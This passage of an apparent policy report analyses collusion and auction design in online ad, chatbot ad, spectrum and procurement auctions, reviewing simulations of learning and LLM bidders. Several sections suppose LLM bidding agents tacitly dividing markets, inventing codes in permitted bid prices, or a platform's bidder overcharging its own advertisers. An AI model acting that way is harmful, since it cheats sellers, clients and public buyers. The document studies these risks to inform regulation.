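| Auction | Benchmark without agency | Q-learning, separate | Q-learning, agency | Neural network, separate | Neural network, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 advertisers, 2 slots | 10 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 advertisers, 4 slots | 96 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 83.8 |
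| 4 advertisers, 3 slots | 390 | 404 | 362 | 344 | 329 |
| 3 advertisers, most clicks in the top slot | 990 | 885 | 887 | 827 | 803 |
| 3 advertisers with similar values | 43 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 34.0 |

Revenue fell in all five auctions with neural-network programs, by 3% to 25%, though some of these averages are imprecise. With Q-learning programs, it fell clearly in only two. Decarolis and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of combinations that one program has to explore when it bids for two clients. The five-advertiser comparison with Q-learning is also confounded, because the agency version used coarser bid steps and a different learning rate.

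An agency using an LLM could describe the trick in a prompt, so the model wouldn't need a million practice rounds to find it. No one has published a test of an LLM bidding for two rival advertisers. But there is some evidence from real markets that buyer power matters. Decarolis and Rovigatti found in 2021 that the growing concentration of demand had significantly reduced Google's revenue.

### What the bidders can see

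Yahoo used to show advertisers all the bids in its search auctions, while Google keeps them private. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, simulated both policies with three Q-learning bidders and two slots. Hiding rivals' bids raised the platform's revenue by 22%.

This seems to contradict the first-price simulations, where losing Q-learning programs learned how to win from the minimum winning bid. The payment rule may explain the difference. In a GSP auction, a program that sees the other bids can also work out how far it can lower its own bid without losing its slot, and the lower bid reduces the price of the slot above. Decarolis and colleagues did find that advertisers who won slots bid less when they had more data.

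Google has given search advertisers less data over time. In September 2020 it stopped reporting the searches that triggered an ad unless many users had entered them. Industry specialists estimated that this hid at least 20% of search terms. In July 2021 it began matching keywords to a wider range of searches, which made it harder to connect a bid to its results. Google said the 2020 change protected users' privacy. That may well be true, but according to these simulations, withholding data from search advertisers is also profitable.

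### Language models that steer the bidding software

Researchers have tried two ways of combining language models with numerical bidding. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, split the job between two models:

1. A model with 3 billion parameters reads a summary of the last four intervals, including sales and remaining budget. It writes a short analysis and recommends raising or lowering the multiplier.
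2. A smaller language model, modified to read and output numbers directly, takes this advice along with the detailed figures and sets the adjustment.

The first model takes 2.5 seconds and can work ahead of time, while the second takes 0.06 seconds. Li and colleagues trained the first model on whichever of its analyses led to the adjustment with the highest estimated value.

On the denser of two versions of Alibaba's benchmark, the system won 382 sales, compared with 371 for the best system without a language model. A language model prompted to choose the adjustment alone won only 289 and left a quarter of the budget unspent, so the numerical part matters a great deal. Versions of the first model with 7 and 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 3 billion.

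The language model does even less in SemBid, which Zhu, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding*. Fixed templates turn the campaign's goal, recent results and a rule of thumb into sentences such as "Budget is sufficient; bid aggressively". The language model converts these sentences into lists of numbers, and a separate model uses these numbers with the ordinary data to set the multiplier. The strategy comes from the templates, since the language model doesn't write any text.

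At the standard budget on the densest data, SemBid scored 15.7% higher than the same bidding model without the sentences and 5.1% higher than the best alternative. The smallest language model that Zhu and colleagues tried worked best. Removing the strategy sentences eliminated most of the gain.

Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested their systems only on the benchmark and report no use in live campaigns. Both measured how well the advertiser did. Neither reports the seller's revenue or whether competing systems learn to hold bids down, so their results don't show whether the systems would collude.

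LLM agents can also buy ads without bidding on impressions. In October 2025, a group of advertising companies launched the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a buyer's agent ask a seller's agent what ad space is available and book a campaign. An agent that books a package at a quoted price bypasses the auction and any protection its rules provide. In November 2025, IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, published a draft framework for running agents inside an auction platform's own systems, where they can respond quickly enough to take part in auctions.

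### Ads in chatbot answers

Chatbots have created a new kind of ad space. If somebody asks one to recommend hiking boots for an October trip to the Alps, several brands would pay to appear in the answer. They can all see that this person is about to buy, so their values for the slot tend to rise and fall together.

In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) designed an auction that uses this. Suppose the slot is worth 10 to Ada and 8 to Ben when demand is strong, and 5 to Ada and 3 to Ben when it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and the platform can't tell which it faces.

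- A second-price auction without a reserve raises 8 or 3, which averages 5.50.
- The best fixed reserve is 5, and it lifts the average to 6.50.
- If the platform charges Ada 10 when Ben bids 8 and 5 when he bids 3, it gets 7.50.

Ada can't lower her price by bidding less, because only Ben's bid affects it. Real values are less predictable, so Sheng and Guo estimate each advertiser's value from the other bids, as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A bid of b then gets the score

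b − σ × (1 − Φ(z))/φ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The formula subtracts more from a bid that looks low given the other bids. The advertiser with the highest score wins if that score is at least zero, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In one example with two advertisers, a bid of 61 cents from the first raises the platform's estimate of the second's value from 45 to 64.7 cents, so the second has to bid more to win. Bidding the true value is a dominant strategy in a single auction even if the platform's estimates are wrong.

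To test the auction, Sheng and Guo had GPT-4o mini agents bid for outdoor brands in 600 invented conversations. Each agent saw its brand's profile, the conversation and a description of current demand, but not the other bids. The correlation between two brands' bids on the same conversation depended heavily on the prompt. It was 0.78 when the prompt gave facts and left the agents to judge what the conversation was worth, and 0.06 when it gave conversion figures and told them to calculate step by step. With the second prompt, 80% of the bids were also 10 cents or less.

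None of this correlation is collusion, because the agents couldn't react to each other. Sheng and Guo attribute it to demand alone, since it disappears once they subtract the average bid for each conversation and level of demand. But this subtraction would also remove any habit that copies of the same model share, such as overreacting to the words "very strong". Bids from agents built on different models might be less correlated.

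The main revenue test used a third prompt, which described each brand's behaviour and produced a correlation of +0.66:

| Auction | Average revenue in cents |
|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 28.4 |
| Best auction if values were independent | 34.7 |
| Second-price with a tuned reserve | 35.6 |
| Neural network trained on past bids | 37.4 |
| Sheng and Guo's auction | 37.8 |

The new auction earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a tuned reserve, and 9.2% more than the auction that treated values as independent. It beat the latter partly because it sold in 90% of cases instead of 70%. But a single fixed reserve delivers about three-quarters of the improvement over a plain second-price auction. With calculating bidders, Sheng and Guo's auction earned 7% less than the tuned reserve. The prompt mattered far more than the auction rules, since these bidders paid only 5 cents on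 average.

The tests also treated each auction as a one-off. In a repeated auction, advertisers could bid low to make the platform underestimate their values. Using rivals' bids to set prices can also give a bidding ring more to gain from collusion. If Ben bids 3 when demand is strong, Ada pays 5 instead of 10, saving 5. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 5, the same low bid saves her only 3.

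*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that today's chatbot ads mostly occupy fixed slots attached to the answer. It presents a design from Alibaba, tested only in simulation, that lets bids influence the wording of the answer itself. Each advertiser pays its bid multiplied by its expected clicks. A slightly higher bid brings slightly more clicks instead of the whole slot, much as a slightly lower price brings a shop slightly more customers. The evidence of LLM agents colluding in pricing games may therefore apply better here than in an ordinary auction. The platform would also have no single minimum winning bid to report.

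### When the platform also does the bidding

A platform that bids for all its advertisers sees their goals and budgets and controls their bids, which most bidding rings can't do. Unlike a ring, it earns more when bids are high, so advertisers risk overpaying. If a first-price bid of 80 cents would win an impression worth $1, the platform's software could still bid 95 cents, and an advertiser who sees only daily totals would have trouble noticing. In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority listed automated bidding and reserve prices among the levers that a platform with market power might use.

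*Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets* (Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments and simulations of search auctions that show how a platform can use its better information to raise revenue significantly, at the expense of independent advertisers. They also show why a platform would prefer to sell a bidding service rather than the data behind it.

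A platform that serves its advertisers well can still harm consumers. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions* (2023) uses a theoretical model to compare campaigns that the platform manages entirely with auctions in which it supplies data. The managed campaign that is best for the platform shows people the right products, but it also raises the prices that sellers charge elsewhere, which leaves consumers worse off.

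LLM bidders would add to the platform's influence because whoever supplies the bidder also writes much of its prompt. In Fish and colleagues' auctions, a reminder that higher bids win more often was enough to raise bids to about full value. A platform could include that reminder without breaking any auction rule.

### Rules that suit this market

Reserve prices should be the first remedy, because they help whatever the cause of low bids. In the agency example, a minimum price of 2.30 for the second slot would restore all the lost revenue. The platform would have to base that price on what clicks lead to, such as sales, rather than on bids, because the agency has already lowered them.

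Agencies should declare which of their clients compete for the same keywords. The platform can then count those clients as one bidder when it assesses competition for a keyword. Banning shared agencies would be excessive, since small advertisers may have no other expert help.

**Feedback** to bidders should depend on the payment rule. In first-price display auctions with several bidders, it makes sense to tell each bidder privately the minimum bid that would have won. In generalized second-price (GSP) auctions, giving bidders more data will probably reduce the platform's revenue, but it helps advertisers, and in simulations it improved the match between ads and slots. A regulator may reasonably weigh these effects differently from the platform. Either way, independent bidders should get the same data as the platform's own bidding service.

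A platform should keep the bidders it supplies to advertisers separate from the team that runs the auction, and an outside auditor should check those bidders' bids and prompts against the advertisers' goals. Advertisers can also test the platform's bidder themselves by randomly splitting a campaign between it and an independent bidder, with equal budgets, and comparing the cost per sale.

Payment rules can stay as they are for now. Most advertisers have budgets, and first-price auctions earned more from pacing programs in Rawat's simulations. A chatbot platform should start with a tuned reserve and measure the correlation between bids before using one advertiser's bid to price another's. In Sheng and Guo's tests, pricing from other advertisers' bids clearly beat the tuned reserve only when the correlation was above about 0.3. Capping how far one bid can move a rival's price would limit what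 colluding advertisers could gain.

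## Spectrum auctions

A country may hold a major spectrum auction only once every few years, whereas advertisers bid against each other thousands of times a day. But a single spectrum auction can last for hundreds of rounds, and telecoms companies have used those rounds to divide up licences without speaking to each other. Regulators have since blocked the most obvious ways of signalling through bids. Their rules do much less to stop companies from keeping prices low by asking for fewer licences, which an LLM bidder could do without coded signals.

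### How governments sell radio licences

A spectrum licence lets a company use a band of radio frequencies in a particular area. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award licences through hearings or lotteries, and began auctioning them in 1994. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe the format of its early sales, the simultaneous ascending auction:

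1. All the licences are on sale at once, and bidding takes place in rounds.
2. In each round, a company can bid on any of the licences, but must beat the highest bid so far by a minimum amount.
3. The FCC publishes the results after each round.
4. Bidding on every licence ends when a whole round passes without a new bid. The highest bidders pay what they bid.

Companies would rather wait and see what others do, so an activity rule forces them to keep bidding. Each licence counts for a number of units, usually based on its bandwidth and the population it covers. A company's eligibility is the number of units it may bid on, and the rule updates it after every round:

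new eligibility = min(old eligibility, active units / required share)

Suppose a company has an eligibility of 100 units and the required share is 80%. If it is bidding on or already leading for licences worth only 60 units, its eligibility falls permanently to 60/0.8 = 75. Some companies avoided this by "parking", which means bidding on licences they didn't want until it was time to bid on the ones they did.

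The FCC now uses clock auctions for mobile licences. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*, reports that the next one will start on April 27, 2027. The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-band* (2026) set out the proposed rules in July. Each of 406 areas has eight identical blocks of spectrum. In each round, the FCC names a price per block for every area, and bidders say how many blocks they want. If bidders want more than eight blocks in an area, the price there rises, at first by 10% a round. Bidding stops when no area has excess demand, and all the winners in an area pay the same price per block. Winners can then bid extra for particular frequencies. The FCC has since adopted its final procedures, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*.

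Some governments use a *combinatorial clock auction*, which adds bids on packages of licences. Suppose two neighbouring areas are worth 10 to Ada together but only 2 each on their own. If she bids up to 5 on each, she could win just one for 5 and lose 3. A package bid gets her both or neither. After the clock rounds, bidders submit sealed bids for as many packages as they like, and a computer picks the combination of bids with the highest total. Winners pay roughly the least that would still have won. (Like VCG auctions, these can reward bidders who use false names.)

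### Why companies ask for less

A company that wants several identical blocks pushes up the price of all of them by competing for the last one. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) gives an example with two blocks and two bidders. Each bidder values the second block as much as the first, at somewhere from 0 to 100 per block. The price starts at zero, and each bidder can see how many blocks the other wants.

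Say a block is worth 80 to Ada. If she and Ben ask for one block each, the auction ends immediately and she gains 80. To win both blocks, she has to keep asking for two until Ben drops out at his own value, b. She then gains 2(80 − b) if b is below 80, and nothing otherwise. On average that comes to

80²/100 = 64

so she does better by settling for one. The same is true of any value v below 100, because v²/100 is less than v. Ben's calculation is the same, and under Cramton and Schwartz's assumptions, splitting the blocks at a price of zero is the only equilibrium. If both had bid for two blocks up to their full values, the seller would have received 66.7 on average. In a sealed version of this auction, full-value bidding is also an equilibrium, so letting the bidders watch each other makes things worse for the seller.

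A bidder that wants several licences can sometimes lower the price it pays by bidding for fewer of them, which economists call demand reduction. A competent LLM bidder ought to do this even without an agreement with its rivals or fear of punishment in later auctions, so a seller can't treat it as evidence of collusion.

Real licences differ in size and value, and companies already own networks in some places. Even if all the bidders want to split the licences, it may not be obvious who should get which. Cramton and Schwartz argue that bidders used signals to settle this.

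### Two cases of signalling through bids

In Germany in 1999, Mannesmann and T-Mobile were competing for blocks of mobile spectrum, and each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on half the blocks and 20 million on the rest. The odd number makes sense because adding 10% brings it to 20 million. T-Mobile could take the cheaper half for 20 million and leave Mannesmann the other half at the same price. T-Mobile did so, and bidding soon ended.

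The American signals were more hostile. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC sold 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars, and bids often ran into the millions, so putting a message in the last three digits cost almost nothing.

USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. After they had outbid each other there several times, USWest bid $313,378 in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading since round 24. McLeod had to raise its own bid by $58,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 in Marshalltown, another market where McLeod was leading. McLeod took back Marshalltown and left Rochester to USWest.

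Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of retaliation like this. The retaliating company won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without them. So the digits made little difference, because a rival could usually work out why another company had bid against it in a distant market.

Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum by population. On the two blocks open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. That gap may overstate the effect of signalling, because the six may have differed in other ways. Prices weren't clearly lower on the licences they won by signalling, but those may have been the most contested. Cramton and Schwartz also stress that their evidence of the bidders' intent is circumstantial.

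Both cases are famous among economists, so the training text of most large models very probably includes them. An LLM bidder still might not recognise an offer like Mannesmann's during an auction, or act on it.

### Limits on what a bid can say

The FCC responded first by taking away the free choice of digits. Under "click-box" bidding, companies choose from a short menu of amounts, typically the minimum bid and then steps of about 10% of that minimum. Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions:

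| Auction | Year bidding began | Menu of bids | Bidders' names hidden | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS C block | 1995 | No | No | 48.7% |
| Auction 35 | 2000 | Yes | No | 1.1% |
| AWS-1 | 2006 | Yes | No | 1.5% |
| 700 MHz | 2008 | Yes | Yes | 0.03% |

The drop after the first auction is huge, but Bajari and Yeo point out that the first auction also had many small bidders and no minimum opening bids.

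Bidders who must choose their bids from a menu cannot spell out "378". Mannesmann could still have signaled by choosing the first step for half the blocks and the second step for the rest. A clock auction prevents this because the auctioneer sets one price for all identical blocks.

The FCC's proposed clock rules still leave bidders some numbers to choose. A company that wants to cut its demand while the price is rising can name the exact price at which it does so, in multiples of $1,000 once a block costs more than $100,000. If a block is going from $10 million to $11 million, there are 1,001 possible prices, which is more than enough to name any of the 406 areas. An LLM bidder could easily invent such a code. (When Agrawal and colleagues cut their agents' messages to five characters, some switched to single symbols.)

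But rivals would rarely see the number, because during the auction the FCC would publish it only if that particular cut made demand equal supply. The sender would also have to give up a block to send it. Allowing only ten prices per round would close this channel, and the price would still be accurate to about 1%.

### Hidden names and published demand

A company can retaliate only if it knows who bid against it. In the AWS-1 auction, T-Mobile led the bidding for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile took Hawaii back in round 117 and in the same round made its only bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

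The FCC hid bidders' names for the first time in the 700 MHz auction. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 cases of apparent retaliation in the earlier AWS-1 auction and 17 in the 700 MHz auction. By their loosest, they counted 317 and 275. Companies placed more than twice as many bids in the 700 MHz auction, so apparent retaliation per bid fell by more than half on either definition. Some of the remaining cases were probably coincidence, since bidders didn't know whom they were bidding against.

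Under the proposed rules for 2027, the FCC would publish only the total demand and the price for each area after each round. Names, deposits and eligibility would stay secret until the auction ended. This hides little when only two companies are left. Suppose Ada and Ben both ask for all eight blocks in an area:

| Round | Ada asks for | Ben asks for | Published demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
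| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

After round 2, Ben subtracts his own eight blocks from the total demand of 12 and sees that Ada has halved her demand. If he also asks for four, he in effect accepts Mannesmann's offer, and the price stops rising. The activity rule makes Ada's offer more believable, because she soon loses the right to ask for eight again unless she uses the spare units in another area. With three or more bidders, Ben can see that somebody has cut back but not who.

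An LLM bidder could do this subtraction for 406 areas after every round and compare the results with public records of who already owns which licences. A team of analysts with a spreadsheet can do the same, so the main difference is cost. There is also some evidence that LLM agents divide markets without communicating. In a study by Lin and colleagues, the agents each withdrew from one of two products.

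Retaliation is riskier in a clock auction. Suppose Ada asks for extra blocks in Ben's home area to push up his price. She needs enough eligibility to do this, and she may be unable to drop the blocks later, because the FCC's system refuses any reduction that would take demand below supply. An LLM bidder that misread that rule could end up buying licences it had bid on only to punish a rival.

### The ban on communication

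FCC rules forbid applicants to communicate with each other "in any manner" about their bids or bidding strategies. The ban starts at the application deadline and lasts until the winners' down payments are due. In Auction 113, the FCC's mobile spectrum sale of June 2026, it ran from February 11 to July 13. The rules for that auction also limited information about bidders and imposed a duty to report prohibited contacts, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026).

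The ban applies to a company whether a person or a program does its bidding. If two agents exchange messages about who should win the Chicago license, both companies may have violated it. Companies can't report a contact they don't know about, so a company that uses an LLM agent should keep the agent's full logs and block the agent's access to outside channels.

The rule is less clear about shared suppliers. Its definition of an applicant includes the applicant's officers, directors and anyone who owns at least 10% of it, but doesn't mention a software vendor that serves two applicants. If the vendor's system passed one client's plans to the other, the ban would presumably still apply, since the information would have travelled between applicants. But if two separate copies of the same model reach the same plan, no information has passed between the applicants.

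The ban also does not stop a company from reacting to published demand. Ben's cut from eight blocks to four is lawful and, on the numbers above, sensible.

### Simulated bidders

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software bidders by trial and error to play clock auctions. None of them was a language model. Spectrum auctions are far too big to simulate in full, because B possible bids in each of r rounds give about Bʳ possible histories. d'Eon and colleagues recommend starting with two or three products and at most ten rounds.

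They used this method to study how an auctioneer should respond when several bidders try to cut their demand for the same product and granting every request would leave some of it unsold. Changing the rule for these cases changed how the trained bidders bid, which substantially affected both revenue and the length of the auction. A designer who assumed that bidders simply ask for whatever looks best at current prices would have predicted the opposite effect.

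d'Eon and colleagues' warning about information may matter more for LLM bidders. When the simulated bidders knew each other's values, the auctions often ended in a single round. They consider this coordination unrealistic and recommend making bidders uncertain about their rivals. With that uncertainty, auctions lasted longer, and bidders with low values sometimes imitated stronger ones to get a better deal. An LLM agent that could infer rivals' values from company reports, coverage maps and old bids would be somewhat closer to the position of the bidders who knew each other's values. This is speculation, but it could be tested in the same kind of simulation.

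### LLMs that help bidders describe packages

Language models could also help bidders value packages of licences. Ten licences make 1,023 possible packages, too many for any company to value individually. The usual remedy is a proxy, a program that asks the bidder questions and bids on its behalf, but it may have to ask a great many of them.

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built proxies that let bidders answer in ordinary language. A bidder might say that it needs both halves of a city, which tells the proxy something about many packages at once. In simulations, the best design reached nearly efficient results with a fifth as many questions as the classical method. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports better allocations and less effort for participants in a related problem that includes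 assigning students to courses.

A proxy like this could help small companies that can't afford auction consultants, and their extra bids would make it harder for large companies to divide the licences among themselves. But the client's answers would reveal what it is willing to pay, so neither the seller nor a vendor that also serves rivals should be able to see them.

The FCC already offers a much simpler proxy, which lets a bidder tell the system in advance to cut its demand to a given number of blocks at a given price. An LLM bidder using it would not have to make the repeated decisions that GPT-5 mini never completed.

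### How big the risk is

Published bids look the same whether a person or a language model chose them, so outsiders can't tell how much companies already rely on language models in spectrum auctions. Bidders can upload their bids as a file, which software could easily write. In 2024, d'Eon and colleagues expected no near-term interest in letting bots bid in these auctions without human oversight, reasoning that no large company would risk its future on an algorithm facing unknown opponents.

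The FCC's Auction 113 raised $3.57 billion, according to *Winning Bidders Announced for Auction 113* (2026). With this much money at stake, companies can afford to have people check every bid. Rules also change from one sale to the next, so software that learns by trial and error has little relevant experience.

These are good reasons to doubt that unsupervised agents will collude in spectrum auctions soon, but weaker reasons to expect competitive prices. Although sales are rare, bidders can learn to interpret each other's bids within a single auction, since the 1996 auction lasted 275 rounds. Human approval won't keep prices competitive if an LLM adviser recommends cutting demand and the managers agree, which they have good reason to do because the advice is legal and profitable. Companies have hired human advisers for this for decades, so LLMs may mainly spread the tactic to bidders who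 would otherwise have competed harder than was in their interest.

The structure of spectrum markets makes it easy for bidders to divide the licences among themselves. The FCC (2026) qualified 17 bidders for Auction 113, and seven of them won all 200 licences. In 2027 there will be eight identical blocks in every area and only three nationwide carriers, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. The carriers could split the blocks three, three and two in each area, and take turns accepting the smaller share in different areas.

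The proposed opening prices offer little protection. In the 50 largest areas, they are 3 cents per megahertz for each person covered, or $3 million for a 20-megahertz block covering 5 million people. Bidders paid an average of 54 cents in AWS-1 and $1.28 in the 700 MHz auction. Those were different frequencies in different years, but if upper C-band spectrum is worth a similar amount, an early split could cost the government most of its revenue. The FCC says that opening bids in past auctions affected the number of rounds more than the final prices. That is to be expected when bidders compete, but it is weak evidence about auctions in which they don't.

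Higher opening prices would therefore be the most useful change, especially in areas where only two or three companies are likely to bid. The FCC could base them on resale prices and past sales of similar frequencies, and set them low enough that an error doesn't leave much spectrum unsold. It could also publish demand in broad ranges, such as "nine to twelve blocks", instead of exact totals. Bidders would learn a little less about what the spectrum is worth to others, but Ben would find it harder to tell whether Ada had just offered him half the spectrum.

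## Procurement auctions

A city that repairs roads every year buys from the same handful of firms, on similar terms and often on a fixed schedule, which makes it easy for suppliers to settle into a pattern. Simulations disagree about whether software suppliers would settle into one in ordinary lowest-price tenders, and nobody seems to have published a test of LLM suppliers competing in repeated sealed tenders. The evidence from laboratory auctions with people is clearer, and shows that buyers pay too much when suppliers can watch each other's prices but don't know how the buyer will pick the winner.

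### What is different about buying

The UK government's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) puts the country's public procurement at about £400 billion a year. It estimates that bid rigging can raise prices by 20% or more and may cost the economy from £1 billion to over £3 billion.

Often only a few firms have the licences, equipment and staff for a contract. Public buyers tend to publish who won and at what price, because transparency laws require it. Those laws were a response to cartels and have helped investigators find them, but the published records can also train bidding software. Buyers usually care about quality too, so they may not want the cheapest offer.

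Buyers mostly use one of three formats:

- In a sealed tender, suppliers submit one price each by a deadline, and the lowest acceptable bid wins.
- In an open reverse auction, suppliers see the current prices and can undercut them until nobody wants to go lower.
- In a buyer-determined auction, suppliers also undercut each other in the open, but the buyer picks the winner afterwards and may choose a more expensive offer.

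A cartel rigged sealed tenders for road contracts in the Swiss canton of Ticino. According to *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), officials opened the bids after the deadline and recorded every price with the bidder's name. Tenders typically attracted three to eight bids, and in the cartel years the lowest always won. The data cover 183 rigged tenders from January 1999 to March 2005 and 40 competitive ones from the following year. If cartel members can see a record of each bidder's price, they can tell immediately whether one of them has cheated.

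### Two simulations of lowest-price tenders

Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, simulated reverse auctions like those the US military uses for small, uniform contracts. Two Q-learning programs acted as suppliers with no costs, and each could bid any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to a ceiling of 1. The lower bidder won, and tied bidders split the contract. Each program remembered both bids from the previous round. Tai ran the simulation 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each.

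By the end of the runs, the suppliers bid about 0.6 on average, compared with a competitive bid of 1/6. Even at the 5th percentile of the runs, a supplier bid 0.5. In the run that Tai describes in detail, both suppliers settled at about 4/6, and each had learned to bid 1/6 if the other dropped to 3/6. Tai says this suggests punishment but doesn't prove it.

With a third supplier, the average bid fell to 2/6. Part of that fall comes from the coarse bid steps rather than a change in collusion. When two suppliers both bid 2/6, each earns 1/6, and undercutting to 1/6 also earns 1/6, so 2/6 is an equilibrium of a single auction. With three suppliers, sharing at 2/6 earns each only 1/9, while undercutting still earns 1/6. Adding a supplier therefore lowers the highest competitive bid from 2/6 to 1/6, but the three programs still bid twice that on average.

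Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their suppliers chose between a fair price and one 30% higher. If everyone chose the high price, they shared the contract at that price. Otherwise, those who had bid the fair price shared it and the rest got nothing. Each run had 100 auctions. These are the results for two equal suppliers, with the average price worked out from how often both bid high:

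| Learning program | Both bid fair | Both bid high | Average price above fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 70% | 3% | 1% |
| MAPPO (neural network) | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| D3QN (neural network) | 37% | 16% | 5% |
| UCB | 40% | 58% | 17% |

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists coordination that nobody has engineered. Their D3QN results support this conclusion. The two programs each bid high about 40% of the time and both bid high in 16% of auctions, which is the rate expected if they bid independently.

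Upper confidence bound (UCB) is the exception. It always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate and never chooses at random, so identical copies nearly always make the same choice. They get little chance to learn that undercutting is profitable, because one copy bid low while the other bid high in only 2% of auctions. With five suppliers, UCB programs still all bid high in 43% of auctions when the suppliers were equal, but in only 8% when they differed in market power.

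The two studies differ mainly in how long the programs had to learn. After 100 rounds, Tai's programs were still choosing at random more than 99% of the time, so they wouldn't have looked collusive either. At one contract a week, the full 100,000 rounds would take over 1,900 years.

Tai's suppliers also had more to gain. Let d again be the value of the next round's profit relative to this one's, and suppose that cheating ends the arrangement for good. Two suppliers in the game of Sadoune and colleagues each earn 0.65 of the fair price per round if both bid high, 1 in the round when one cheats, and 0.5 in every round after that. Holding the high price pays if

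0.65/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + 0.5d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.7

In Tai's auction, the same calculation for two suppliers who bid 4/6 gives d ≥ 0.4. The simulated prize in the two-price game is probably too small because the game counts the whole price as profit. If costs are 90% of the fair price, raising the price by 30% quadruples the winner's profit.

A buyer can't predict from either study what LLM suppliers will do. The long training period in Tai's study is less reassuring than it looks, because an LLM bidder has already been trained on text about markets and cartels. The UCB result is a reason to worry about suppliers that run the same model with little randomness.

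### Electricity: a tender every hour

Wholesale electricity markets come closer to Tai's number of rounds. Generators bid to supply power, often for each hour of the day, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. Every generator in the same place gets the same price, which is the cost, according to the bids, of supplying one more unit there.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four learning generators in 18 versions of a small market, with 100,000 rounds in each. The versions combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and networks with or without line limits. Prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them.

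The line limits matter because they can prevent one generator from replacing another. The four generators can produce 157 megawatts in total, and demand never exceeds 96. Any three of them could supply everybody if the lines had no limits. With the limits, a town may depend on one nearby plant, which can then charge a high price without help from its rivals.

To distinguish this from tacit collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran a test close to the forced undercut described earlier on the three most suspicious versions that were suitable for it. They made one generator bid for its own immediate profit and observed how the others responded. In two low-demand versions, rivals cut their bids, which hurt the deviator, and later returned to their old bids. In the third version, no rival punished the deviator, and the high prices looked like local market power.

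They then retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no interest in future profit. The punishment disappeared from the two low-demand versions, but the bids mostly stayed high. So even where the generators had learned to punish, much of the high price didn't depend on it. A buyer facing high bids from LLM suppliers could also confuse collusion with a lack of competition. If only one firm can serve a remote district, hiding the bids won't lower its price, but a price ceiling or a second supplier might.

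### When the buyer keeps its options open

Buyer-determined auctions are common because they let a company weigh reliability or technical quality after it has seen the prices. Fugger, Katok and Wambach (2016), in *Collusion in Dynamic Buyer-Determined Reverse Auctions*, showed that this flexibility lets suppliers keep prices high even if they compete only once.

Suppose Ada and Ben are now suppliers, and the buyer will accept a price of at most 150. The buyer would pay up to 10 more for one of them than for the other, but neither supplier knows which one the buyer prefers.

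1. Both bid 150, and each has an even chance of winning.
2. If Ada cuts her bid to 145, her chances don't change. She still wins only if the buyer prefers her.
3. If she cuts it to 139, Ben can no longer win, so he comes down to 148. Their chances are even again, but both would now earn less.
4. Ada can win for certain only by going more than 10 below Ben's cost, which may leave her with hardly any profit.

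So neither wants to be the first to lower their bid. If the buyer had promised to take the lowest bid, Ben would know he was losing as soon as Ada undercut him, and both would keep lowering their bids until one of them was bidding at cost.

Fugger and colleagues tested this with 372 people whose costs were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. They shuffled the groups after every auction. The table shows the buyer's average total cost, including the cost of ending up with a supplier it doesn't prefer. An auction counts as collusive if every supplier stopped bidding above its cost while it still had a chance of winning.

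| Suppliers | Value of the buyer's preference | Ceiling | Cost if the lowest bid wins | Cost if the buyer decides later | Collusive auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 68.5 | 74.1 | 45% |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 150 | 68.5 | 126.9 | 74% |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 57.3 | 71.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 150 | 42.3 | 56.4 | 10% |
| 4 | 30 | 150 | 57.3 | 100.6 | 40% |

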